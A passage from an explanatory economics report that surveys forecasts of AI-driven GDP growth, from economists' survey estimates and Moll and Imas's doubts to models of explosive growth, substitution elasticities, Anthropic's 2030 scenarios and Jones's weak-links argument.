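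Each economist gave a low, middle and high forecast of growth, first overall and then assuming rapid progress. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each set of three. From the two curves and the probability the economist gave to rapid progress, they worked out the growth that economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They then pooled everyone's forecasts of growth to 2030. The pooled forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers divided the variance of these forecasts, a measure of spread, into four parts.

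| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

The pace of AI progress accounts for 5.2 percent of the variance in total, nearly all of it from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement among them. Disagreement about how AI would affect growth accounts for 16.1 percent, roughly fifty times as much as disagreement about AI's progress.

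The economists disagreed about AI, despite the 0.3 percent. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because they thought that rapid progress would add only about one point to growth. Raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent therefore raises an average forecast by just 0.13 points. If they had thought that rapid progress would add 20 points, the same change in probability would have raised the forecast by 2.7 points.

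The method may also count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about the economy. It treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, though this probably matters little, since the median growth forecasts for the two are only 0.6 points apart. Two people who both imagine rapid progress may also have different technology in mind. Karger and colleagues consider this problem small, because participants' written explanations described broadly similar technology.

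Cunningham was comparing a different set of forecasts, ranging from Acemoglu's, in which AI affects very little of the economy, to models in which machines eventually do nearly everything. Differences that large in what AI can do are bound to produce very different growth rates, but his explanation works less well for people who agree about the technology. Cowen and Dario Amodei both expect very capable AI, but Cowen expects half a percentage point of extra growth, while Amodei expects growth of 10 to 15 percent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to bottlenecks, which economists regard as a serious limit on growth. As AI improves and fewer people doubt its abilities, more of the remaining disagreement will be about the economy.

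### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. They still consider annual growth of 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 percent.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, each additional machine adds less to output than the last, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, this limit weakens or disappears. Moll and Imas show that growth can then suddenly explode in a textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers.

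They argue that such a result needs five things to be true at once:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, instead of turning to goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Customers buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks made possible by AI don't destroy much of the economy's value.
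5. AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

Moll and Imas expect enough of these five conditions to fail that growth will stay in single digits. But the conditions aren't independent, so listing them separately can make the outcome look less likely than it is. If they were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate much of research as well. The fifth condition may not even be necessary, since the textbook growth explosion comes from replacing workers with machines.

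Their case against growth above 10 percent is also stronger than their case for 4 to 5 percent. They say they are not making a forecast. The figure comes from their sense that doubling income in 15 years would already be a lot. That reasoning doesn't rule out 3 percent or 7 percent.

Moll and Imas also suggest that people in the AI industry expect so much more growth mainly because they generalise from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Clark, for example, has said he thinks the wider economy will eventually see what he sees inside Anthropic. Software may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy, because code is unusually easy for AI to write and test.

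### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has also put money on his view. In August 2026, he and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas is not a party to the bet. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person, counting only humans, grows by at least 15 percent within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The terms, in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count.

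Moll and Ho stand to lose $240,000, and the other side $60,000. At these odds, MacAskill's side makes money on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 percent, so its members could take the bet without thinking such growth likely. They may need to put the chance somewhat above 20 percent, because winnings are worth less to people who have already become much richer. MacAskill avoids part of this problem because his winnings would go to charity.

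Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll. But the bet tests only part of the argument. Growth of 12 percent would contradict Moll and Imas, but Moll would still win the bet. The bet also ends in 2033, several years before the period they wrote about does.

### The reply from those who expect more

People who expect faster growth dispute that history supports the economists' forecasts. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, points out that the economy grows much faster today than it did before the Industrial Revolution, and that early farming societies probably grew much faster than the hunter-gatherers before them. On this view, the steady 2 percent growth of the past 150 years is a short part of a longer record that includes several accelerations.

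Besiroglu adds that many countries have had double-digit growth while catching up with richer ones. They built factories, moved workers and found buyers quickly enough for output to grow by 10 percent a year, which weakens Moll and Imas's third doubt, about customers and investment. But these countries could copy technology that others had already invented, so the richest economies may not be able to grow as fast.

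Others reply that growth could accelerate sharply long before machines do every task. In a simulation in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks, though this depends on how much the remaining tasks limit total output.

A model that Moll and Imas cite to support their view also supports this conclusion. They note that Korinek and colleagues get double-digit growth only in the most extreme of their three scenarios. In that scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year by 2030 with AI doing almost half of today's cognitive work. That would be an enormous amount of automation, but far less than automating the whole economy. In the middle scenario, GDP rises by 8 percent by 2030. If that is measured against an economy without further AI gains, AI adds about 2 points to annual growth, which would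 bring the total close to Moll and Imas's 4 to 5 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many of the survey participants with the highest fifth of growth forecasts for 2030 wrote that AI would bring scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh ageing populations and political trouble. Economists with lower forecasts also saw research as the area where AI could add most to growth, but the two groups differed over how much it would add and how soon.

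## The forecasts of explosive growth

The forecasts of 20 to 30 percent growth a year come from asking what happens to an economy once machines can do most or all of the work people now do. Economists built their standard growth models to explain steady growth of 2 or 3 percent a year. When they let machines replace workers in those models, growth usually becomes much faster, and in many of the models it keeps accelerating.

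### Why growth changes when machines replace workers

A rich economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If capital's share of income is a third, doubling capital per worker with nothing else changed would raise output by only about 26 percent, while doubling the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Saving can't keep up with that cost for long, so growth from extra equipment alone eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek explain in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that rich economies have kept growing because technology makes workers about 2 percent more productive every year.

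Machines that could do any job would end the shortage of labour in four steps:

1. A firm buys a machine that does a person's work, such as driving the truck.
2. The economy saves part of its output and spends it on more machine workers and on equipment for them.
3. Workers and equipment now increase together, so new equipment never stands idle for lack of someone to use it. Each addition produces as much as the last.
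4. The larger output pays for a larger addition the next year.

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Capital is accumulable, and Davidson points out that labour used to be too, because more food allowed the population to grow. But since about 1880, people in developed countries have had fewer children as they have become richer. Machine workers would make labour accumulable again.

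### How cheap machine workers must be

In the simplest version of the argument, machines do everything. Let K be the value of all capital, including machine workers, and let A be the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Output is then

Y = A × K

The economy invests a share s of its output, and a share d of its capital wears out each year. Capital therefore changes by s × A × K − d × K over the year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

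growth = s × A − d

As long as A stays the same, output grows at this rate too. The table uses a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent.

| Output per unit of capital (A) | Capital's value in years of output | Growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5.0 | 0% | Never |
| 0.33 | 3.0 | 3% | 22 years |
| 0.60 | 1.7 | 10% | 7 years |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 20% | 4 years |
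| 1.40 | 0.7 | 30% | 2.6 years |

Capital in rich countries is worth roughly three years of output, so A, the annual output per unit of capital, is now about 0.33. If machines took over every job and A stayed there, the economy would grow by about 3 percent a year, no faster than the world economy does today. Explosive growth therefore requires cheap machine workers as well as full automation. For growth of 30 percent a year, capital must produce output equal to its own value in under nine months.

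Better technology would raise A, but the speed depends on which technology improves. If A rose by 1 percent a year, roughly the pace of TFP growth in good decades, it would take about 145 years to get from 0.33 to 1.4. Computer hardware has improved far faster, with prices halving about every two and a half years. At that pace, the same rise in A would take a little over five years. But a machine workforce also needs robots, buildings and power, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast.

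Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turned the condition into a price. In their model, machine workers and other capital are separate, and labour contributes 70 percent of output. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if the cost of a machine that does one average worker's job is below

s^(10/7) × $150,000

With a saving rate of 20 percent, the limit is about $15,000. At 25 percent it is about $21,000.

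To estimate the actual price, Erdil and Besiroglu used a rough figure of 10¹⁵ computations a second for the human brain. If software were as efficient as the brain, the chips and electricity for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. That is almost exactly the limit for a 20 percent saving rate, so growth could easily turn out to be explosive or not. They acknowledge that a brain estimate ten times as high, which is still plausible, would make explosive growth unlikely at those prices. Their formula would then give growth of about 6 percent a year.

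They also assumed that machines hardly wear out, although their cost estimate is based on chips lasting three years. They calculate that if about 30 percent of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to save 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. The estimate also excludes robots. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs around $100,000, several times the limit, though mass production could make robots much cheaper.

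The falling price of chips is the strongest point in favour of their conclusion. If AI able to replace workers took another 10 to 20 years to develop, the hardware to run it could be 10 to 100 times cheaper by then. On this reasoning, growth would be faster the later such AI arrived.

The number of chips is growing quickly too. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual workers if software matched the brain's efficiency. That number has doubled about every ten months for six years. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would match the human workforce of about 3.5 billion people in roughly seven years.

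### Davidson's argument from history

In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson modeled how machine workers would affect economic growth. In his model, growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to around 40 percent, close to the rate at which computers were improving. Davidson's 2021 report combined this reasoning with the long history of growth.

Growth in the richest economies has been steady for 150 years, but growth in world output has accelerated over thousands of years. In the data Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900.

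Davidson attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop. New ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a plough, so doubling the number of people and tools could double output with the old ideas, and more than double it with new ones. The loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. If AI systems could do people's work, including research, higher output would again lead to more workers and more ideas.

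Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. The curve reaches infinity in 2047 when extended. In a version with random variation, the median first year of explosive growth was 2043. Davidson did not treat either date as a forecast, because the curve depends on population rising with output, which no longer happens. The curve applies again only if AI can replace workers.

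The evidence for the loop is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE. Their ranking by initial population exactly matched their ranking by level of technology in 1500. But five regions are a small sample, and estimates of ancient output are highly uncertain. Most research on very long-run growth instead describes a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. Even Roodman's model does not fully explain how fast growth rose at that time.

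Davidson also answered the objection that 30 percent growth is far outside anything on record. Before 1400, the same objection would have ruled out 0.3 percent growth, and before 1900 it would have ruled out 3 percent. China grew by about 9.5 percent a year for four decades, and people already manage businesses that grow by 30 percent a year. Every country would have a strong incentive to remove whatever was slowing growth, and only one would need to succeed.

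Even so, Davidson did not expect explosive growth. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying these gives a probability of just over 10 percent. He also thought explosive growth was unlikely in the 20 years after 2021, because economic data showed no signs of it in any part of the economy.

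### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu gave higher odds of explosive growth two years later. They cite three drivers, including the rapid growth of a machine workforce.

Another is that machine workers could also do research, so a larger workforce would improve technology as well. Using estimates of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, they calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all labour and capital raised output by at least 60 percent. Economists usually assume it would raise output by 100 percent, well above that threshold. The calculation assumes that AI can automate research as well as production.

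The remaining driver is a level effect. With moderate assumptions about how much the unautomated tasks limit output, automating 90 percent of tasks would eventually make output 100 times as large. Growth would average 58 percent a year if the increase took ten years, and 12 percent if it took forty. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument less robust than the other two, partly because it treats machines' output on automated tasks as practically unlimited.

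They then examined nine objections. They thought it unlikely that explosive growth would fail to occur because of regulation, resource shortages, slow automation, unreliable AI or flaws in the statistics. They thought it very unlikely that research would prove too hard, that people's preference for human service would slow growth enough to prevent an explosion, or that physical limits would constrain growth this century. They gave equally little weight to the objection that earlier inventions had not sped up growth, because none of those inventions made it possible to accumulate labour.

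Erdil and Besiroglu's reply on regulation is the most relevant to a pause. They accept that governments could restrict large training runs, which need a lot of easily visible hardware. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result, so a limit would have to cover ever smaller computers. They compare AI with the machinery of the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and machines from leaving the country, but smugglers got both out, and by the 1840s Parliament had repealed the bans. They conclude that regulation might delay AI's economic effects but would probably not hold them off for several decades.

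On resources, they note that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land, and that far more sunlight reaches the Earth than people could currently use. Output could therefore grow about a hundredfold before land ran short, even with no gains in efficiency. Spread over 20 years, a hundredfold increase is 26 percent a year. It is harder to say how fast people and machines could build factories and power stations. Growth in China's best single years, at around 15 percent, was only about half the required rate.

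They also consider the case where AI takes over work very gradually. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 percent a year. They think the transition could plausibly take 30 to 40 years at most, which would give average growth of 26 to 36 percent a year. They assume that automation will eventually be complete and that its total effect will be enormous. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) expects the large gains to come late because growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold the economy back.

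Even if each obstacle is unlikely to block explosive growth, it can be fairly likely that at least one will. If each of the five obstacles that Erdil and Besiroglu call unlikely had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking it, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one did. They argue, however, that the obstacles are related, because AI capable enough to overcome one would probably help with the others.

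They conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, and that a probability below 20 percent would be unreasonably low. Elsewhere in the paper, they put the chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even, without assuming that such AI arrives. The two estimates are consistent only if they consider near-complete automation by 2100 very likely, a view they mention but don't defend there.

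### Which kinds of automation are enough

Trammell and Korinek revised their review of the theory in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026. They explain how growth depends on what machines can do without people.

| What machines can do without people | Long-run effect on growth |
|---|---|
| All production | Growth rises sharply and keeps accelerating as technology improves |
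| All production, with a limited supply of natural resources | Growth rises to a much higher rate and levels off |
| Making machines and buildings, but not consumer goods and services | Capital grows fast, but consumption may not |
| Research only | Anything from little change to explosive growth |
| Both production and research | Growth accelerates even faster in most versions |

The forecasts depend on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution between the two. Today this elasticity is probably no higher than one. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), if the elasticity is below one, long-run growth requires technology that makes workers more productive. If it is above one, an economy can keep growing just by adding capital, provided the capital is productive enough.

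*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes how an economy could cross that threshold without a sudden breakthrough. In its model, labour and capital are hard to substitute at any given moment, but accumulating data and capital lets machines take over more tasks. Labour matters less and less, and output eventually grows explosively. Trammell and Korinek add that rising wages also encourage automation. If machines that can do all work can be built at any price, wages will eventually rise high enough to make them worth buying. They infer that rapid growth will probably come at some point, but this gives no indication of when.

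If machines can build other machines but people still have to provide services, growth in consumption depends on how well extra equipment can substitute for scarce workers. In the middle case, if capital's share of consumer production is a third, 30 percent growth in capital produces 10 percent growth in consumption. If equipment is a poorer substitute for workers, consumption grows only as fast as workers become more productive.

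Natural resources matter less than one might expect. They account for under 5 percent of income, and Trammell and Korinek derive a simple formula for an economy in which machines do everything else:

long-run growth = growth of TFP ÷ natural resources' share of income

If TFP grows by 1 percent a year and the resource share is 5 percent, growth eventually approaches 20 percent a year, which is TFP growth divided by the resource share. With a resource share of 10 percent, growth would approach 10 percent. In today's economy the divisor is labour's share, about two thirds, which gives growth of only 1.5 percent.

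Growth could still take a very long time to reach 20 percent. Starting from today's output per unit of capital, with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, it would take about 80 years to reach even 10 percent. The starting price of machine workers therefore matters as much here as in the simplest model. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that physical capital becomes the new bottleneck once the economy no longer depends on human thinking.

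### Growth rates from simulated economies

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) matched a task-based model to economic data and simulated what happens as the share of tasks that machines can do rises to 100 percent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. Cunningham lists 18 percent growth for their paper. In the simplest model above, that rate would require each unit of capital to produce about 0.92 units of output a year, nearly three times as much as today.

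In their model, growth can also change before automation is complete. If AI becomes able to do new tasks faster than the economy can build machines to do them, people and machines do the same kinds of work. An extra machine can then directly replace a worker, and growth follows the simple equation while this lasts.

GATE, the model behind the 30 percent figure for 2035, also includes the development of AI. Its world economy can spend on more chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms. This spending increases both the number of machine workers and the range of tasks they can do. The model calculates how much investment would be worthwhile, given the output AI would later produce.

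With GATE's standard settings, world growth reaches 23 percent in 2027. Its developers Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, called this "far too aggressive to be plausible". They said they had built GATE to draw general lessons, not to make precise predictions.

They then added three restraints: AI companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't move to other tasks. With all three, growth was 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it still exceeded 30 percent around full automation. Without these restraints, growth above 30 percent required AI that could do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks.

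GATE's dates depend on investment that never took place. In the standard version, the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. The largest commitment that Potlogea and Ho mention, OpenAI's Stargate project, was for $500 billion. Adding the first two restraints lowered the model's initial investment only to 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho offered several possible explanations, including future regulation, the cost of automating physical work and errors in the model, but could not identify the main one.

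The model also leaves out several things that would slow growth, namely the gradual spread of new technology through businesses, the need for robots to do manual work and the market power of AI companies. It also leaves out two things that would speed growth up, which are gains in total factor productivity and rapid AI self-improvement without more hardware. These omissions make its timing unreliable, so GATE is weak evidence for 30 percent growth in 2035. It is more useful for showing that growth in the model stayed fast under every restraint its developers tried.

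In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 percent without robots, and GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. They describe what AI would have to do to produce such growth, but attach no probability to any of their scenarios. They stop at 2030 largely because they don't model advances in robotics.

### Forecasts with dates

Most of these claims describe only what would happen if AI could do nearly all work at a low enough price, so someone can accept all of them and still expect ordinary growth for decades. A forecast of lost output also requires a date for the AI and a probability that growth follows. Davidson gave probabilities for both, but only for the whole century. MacAskill's bet on growth through 2033 is one of the few commitments to a nearer date.

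In late 2026, people who took explosive growth seriously were mainly arguing about when AI would become capable enough to cause it. On November 13, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He changed his forecast mainly because he expects automated research to speed up AI's progress.

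Two weeks later, Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, discussed the same question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil thinks there is around a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. In the conversation itself, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years to a closely related possibility, that AI rapidly improves its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

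Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, much earlier than he used to suggest. In an earlier interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu discussed why AGI might take another three decades. He expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Patel's and Erdil's dates are for what AI will be able to do, not for GDP growth. Patel's 2030 date is for AI experts in every field, which would cover most work done at a computer, but an economy also needs machines that can build, carry and repair things. Erdil's 2040 date includes that physical work, and by then the price of computing may hardly matter. If chip prices kept halving every two and a half years from their 2023 level, the computing for one machine worker would fall from $15,000 to about $135 by 2040. Growth after full automation would then depend mostly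 on the cost of robots, factories and energy, and on how quickly the economy could build them.

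## How much work AI takes over and what the remaining work does to growth

As long as people still do part of the work, AI's effect on growth depends on how much work it has taken over and how essential the rest is to the economy. Even with free and excellent AI diagnoses, a hospital can't treat many more patients unless it finds more nurses to carry out the treatment.

Forecasts of how much of the economy's work AI will take over in the next decade range from about a twentieth to nearly all of it. Forecasters who agree on the share can still expect very different growth, because they disagree about how much the remaining work limits total output.

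### The elasticity of substitution across tasks

Economists describe this limit with the elasticity of substitution across tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose the price of one task halves relative to the price of a second. If the elasticity is one, people use twice as much of the first task relative to the second, and the share of spending on each stays the same. If it is 0.5, they use only about 1.4 times as much, so the first task's share of spending falls. If it is zero, they use the two in fixed proportions whatever the prices, as a bus company needs one driver for each bus.

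If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, the slowest tasks hold back the whole economy, but if it is one or higher, an unlimited supply of a single task would be enough to make total output unlimited.

### When some tasks become free

Take an economy in which labour is the only input and the elasticity is 0.5, and suppose that tasks worth a share w of all spending become free. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, whose output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − w). People also use the free tasks lavishly to save on the costly ones, for example by getting so much free medical advice at home that they need fewer appointments. At an elasticity of 0.5, this raises total output by the same factor again:

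output afterwards ÷ output before = [1/(1 − w)]²

For any elasticity σ below one, the exponent is 1/(1 − σ). With no substitution (σ = 0), the exponent is 1 and only the movement of workers matters.

| Share of tasks that become free | No substitution | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.43 | 1.66 | 2.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 |
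| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 |

Most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, output quadruples each time the remaining human work halves, whether it falls from 100 percent of tasks to 50 or from 2 percent to 1. If AI took over another 3 percent of the original tasks every year, output would grow by about 6 percent in the first year and by 104 percent in the year the automated share went from 90 to 93 percent.

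The hundredfold increase at 90 percent is the level effect that Erdil and Besiroglu counted among their drivers of explosive growth. They add that the temporary gains would still be massive even if regulation or a preference for human service kept large parts of the economy from being automated.

The example overstates the gain because AI is never quite free. If AI only halved the cost of 30 percent of tasks, output would rise by 20 percent instead of doubling. The example also assumes that displaced workers find other jobs. Leaving out capital matters less, because the formula still holds if w is a share of human work and investment continues until capital earns its normal return.

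### Baumol's effect

With an elasticity below one, spending moves towards whatever stays slow and costly to produce. Economists call this Baumol's effect, or Baumol's cost disease. Suppose people split their income equally between two kinds of task, and machines cut the price of one kind to a hundredth of what it was. At an elasticity of 0.5, people then use ten times as much of it relative to the other kind. They spend only a tenth as much on it as on the other kind, so its share of spending falls from 50 percent to 9 percent.

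Further progress on the cheap tasks then adds little. By Hulten's theorem, cutting their cost by another 10 percent raises productivity by 0.9 percent, compared with 5 percent at the start. Cowen relies on this effect when he points to the growing share of health care and education, as do Moll and Imas when they doubt that people will keep spending heavily on what machines produce.

Spending on computers has followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, because prices fell faster than use grew. The statistics date from 2024, so they exclude most of the recent spending on AI chips.

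Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity across tasks of 0.3. They start from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital, which mostly find an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity across tasks must be lower because firms can also replace labour by giving machines new tasks. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which traces back to a study of three broad groups of occupations, and acknowledge that some other estimates are above one.

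All this evidence comes from economies that automated gradually. When 5 percent of tasks become free, it hardly matters whether the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 or 0.5. When 90 percent become free, output becomes 27 times as large with an elasticity of 0.3 and 100 times as large with 0.5, and nobody has observed an economy where that happened.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

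Korinek and colleagues applied this reasoning to the United States in a model published in September 2026. They assume that AI can take over only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. For each scenario, they choose how much of the economy's work, measured by pay, AI can affect by the start of 2030, how much of that work people do with AI, and how much more productive AI makes it.

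| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
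| GDP growth over the previous year | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

To a first approximation, AI raises TFP by labour's share of income, times the share of all work done with AI, times the productivity gain expressed as a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario, this is

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3 percent. The same calculation gives a gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. AI can affect 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times as large a share of that work, and the logarithm of the productivity gain is 2.7 times as large. These three inputs matter about equally, so a forecaster has to be optimistic about all of them to expect the extreme result.

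GDP rises by more than twice as much as TFP because firms invest more. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that when the price of renting capital rises by 1 percent, investors supply 3 percent more of it. If they supplied only 1 percent more, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher instead of 32 percent. If they supplied as much capital as firms wanted at the old return, GDP would be 43 percent higher.

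The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers outright, how many new tasks appear for people and how quickly displaced workers find jobs. These inputs strongly affect wages and unemployment but affect output less. In a test with scarce capital, Korinek and colleagues gave the substantial scenario the extreme scenario's values for all these inputs, and the gain in GDP rose only from 6.4 to 7.2 percent.

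The elasticity of substitution makes little difference by 2030. According to the model's formula for TFP, the gain in the extreme scenario would be about 11 percent with no substitution and about 16 percent with an elasticity of one. The difference is small because AI only slightly more than doubles productivity on 30 percent of the work. Bottlenecks become severe when AI does most tasks at almost no cost, which doesn't happen in any of the three scenarios.

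The 15 percent growth rate in the extreme scenario reflects how fast AI is spreading at the time. Once AI did all cognitive work, further growth from this source would depend on making that work even cheaper. If that work became free, the earlier formula implies that output would grow to about seven times its size, limited by the other 38 percent of work.

Some of the inputs may be too cautious. The mid-2026 figure for how much work AI can affect comes from Claude usage data and gives half weight to work that Claude only assists. The productivity gains start from field trials and the experience of leading firms. Anthropic researchers studied conversations with Claude and estimated that it made people about five times as fast at the tasks they gave it, a much larger gain than even the extreme scenario assumes.

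Besides robotics, Korinek and colleagues leave out most of the feedback from research. In their model, a richer economy spends more on research, but new discoveries do not help AI take over more tasks. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in the extreme scenario than without AI, and the researchers call their estimates of this effect a likely lower bound. Leaving out recessions and financial crises could make the results too high. The scenarios also leave out political obstacles such as a pause, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

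Korinek and Peter McCrory, who also helped develop the model, are economists at Anthropic, which would earn more if businesses adopted AI as widely as in the larger scenarios. Charles Jones, another developer, is a professor at Stanford. Acemoglu, Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

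### Weak links

Jones calls the tasks that hold back the economy "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of one faulty seal. Radiology is another example. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

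Jones and Christopher Tonetti looked for weak links in American economic history. They asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and in private business as a whole, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. In private business, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

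Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would have been lost. The reason is Baumol's effect, in which improving a machine adds less to growth as its task takes up a smaller share of spending.

They modeled future automation as a feedback loop in which higher output pays for more research, which improves machines and lets them take over more tasks. They ran the model under two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

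If machines keep improving at the rate they have across the private sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent in 2030 and approaches 10 percent in 2040. Output in the model then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In Jones's newer version from May, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040.

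The dates in the fast simulation are probably too early even if its assumptions are right. Growth in the simulation starts at 4.2 percent a year, while the American economy has grown by about 2.4 percent a year over the past five years.

Growth in the slow simulation also eventually reaches about 19 percent a year, but this takes far longer than a century. This long-run figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions because the feedback between automation and research is almost strong enough to make growth explode. If machines took over new tasks half as fast, with everything else unchanged, long-run growth would be between 1 and 2 percent a year. The estimate of how fast machines take over tasks comes from ChatGPT, and Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as preliminary.

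They also consider tasks that machines can never do. If these make up 3 percent of all tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work. Even so, for the first 75 years, growth in the slow simulation is almost the same as with full automation.

Jones and Tonetti also suppose that AI does half of all human work, roughly everything people do at a computer, instantly and for free. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. This overstates the bottlenecks because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers produce nothing. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and investment kept pace, output would become 2.7 times as large, as in the table of free tasks above. Retraining half the workforce would take years, so the smaller figure is a better guide to the immediate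 effect and the larger one to the eventual effect.

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, even if growth is slow. He thinks growth could still explode, but that this would happen slowly. In his essay's abstract, he adds that weak links may speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits, since damaging one link can be enough to do great harm.

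### How quickly AI and robots could clear the remaining tasks

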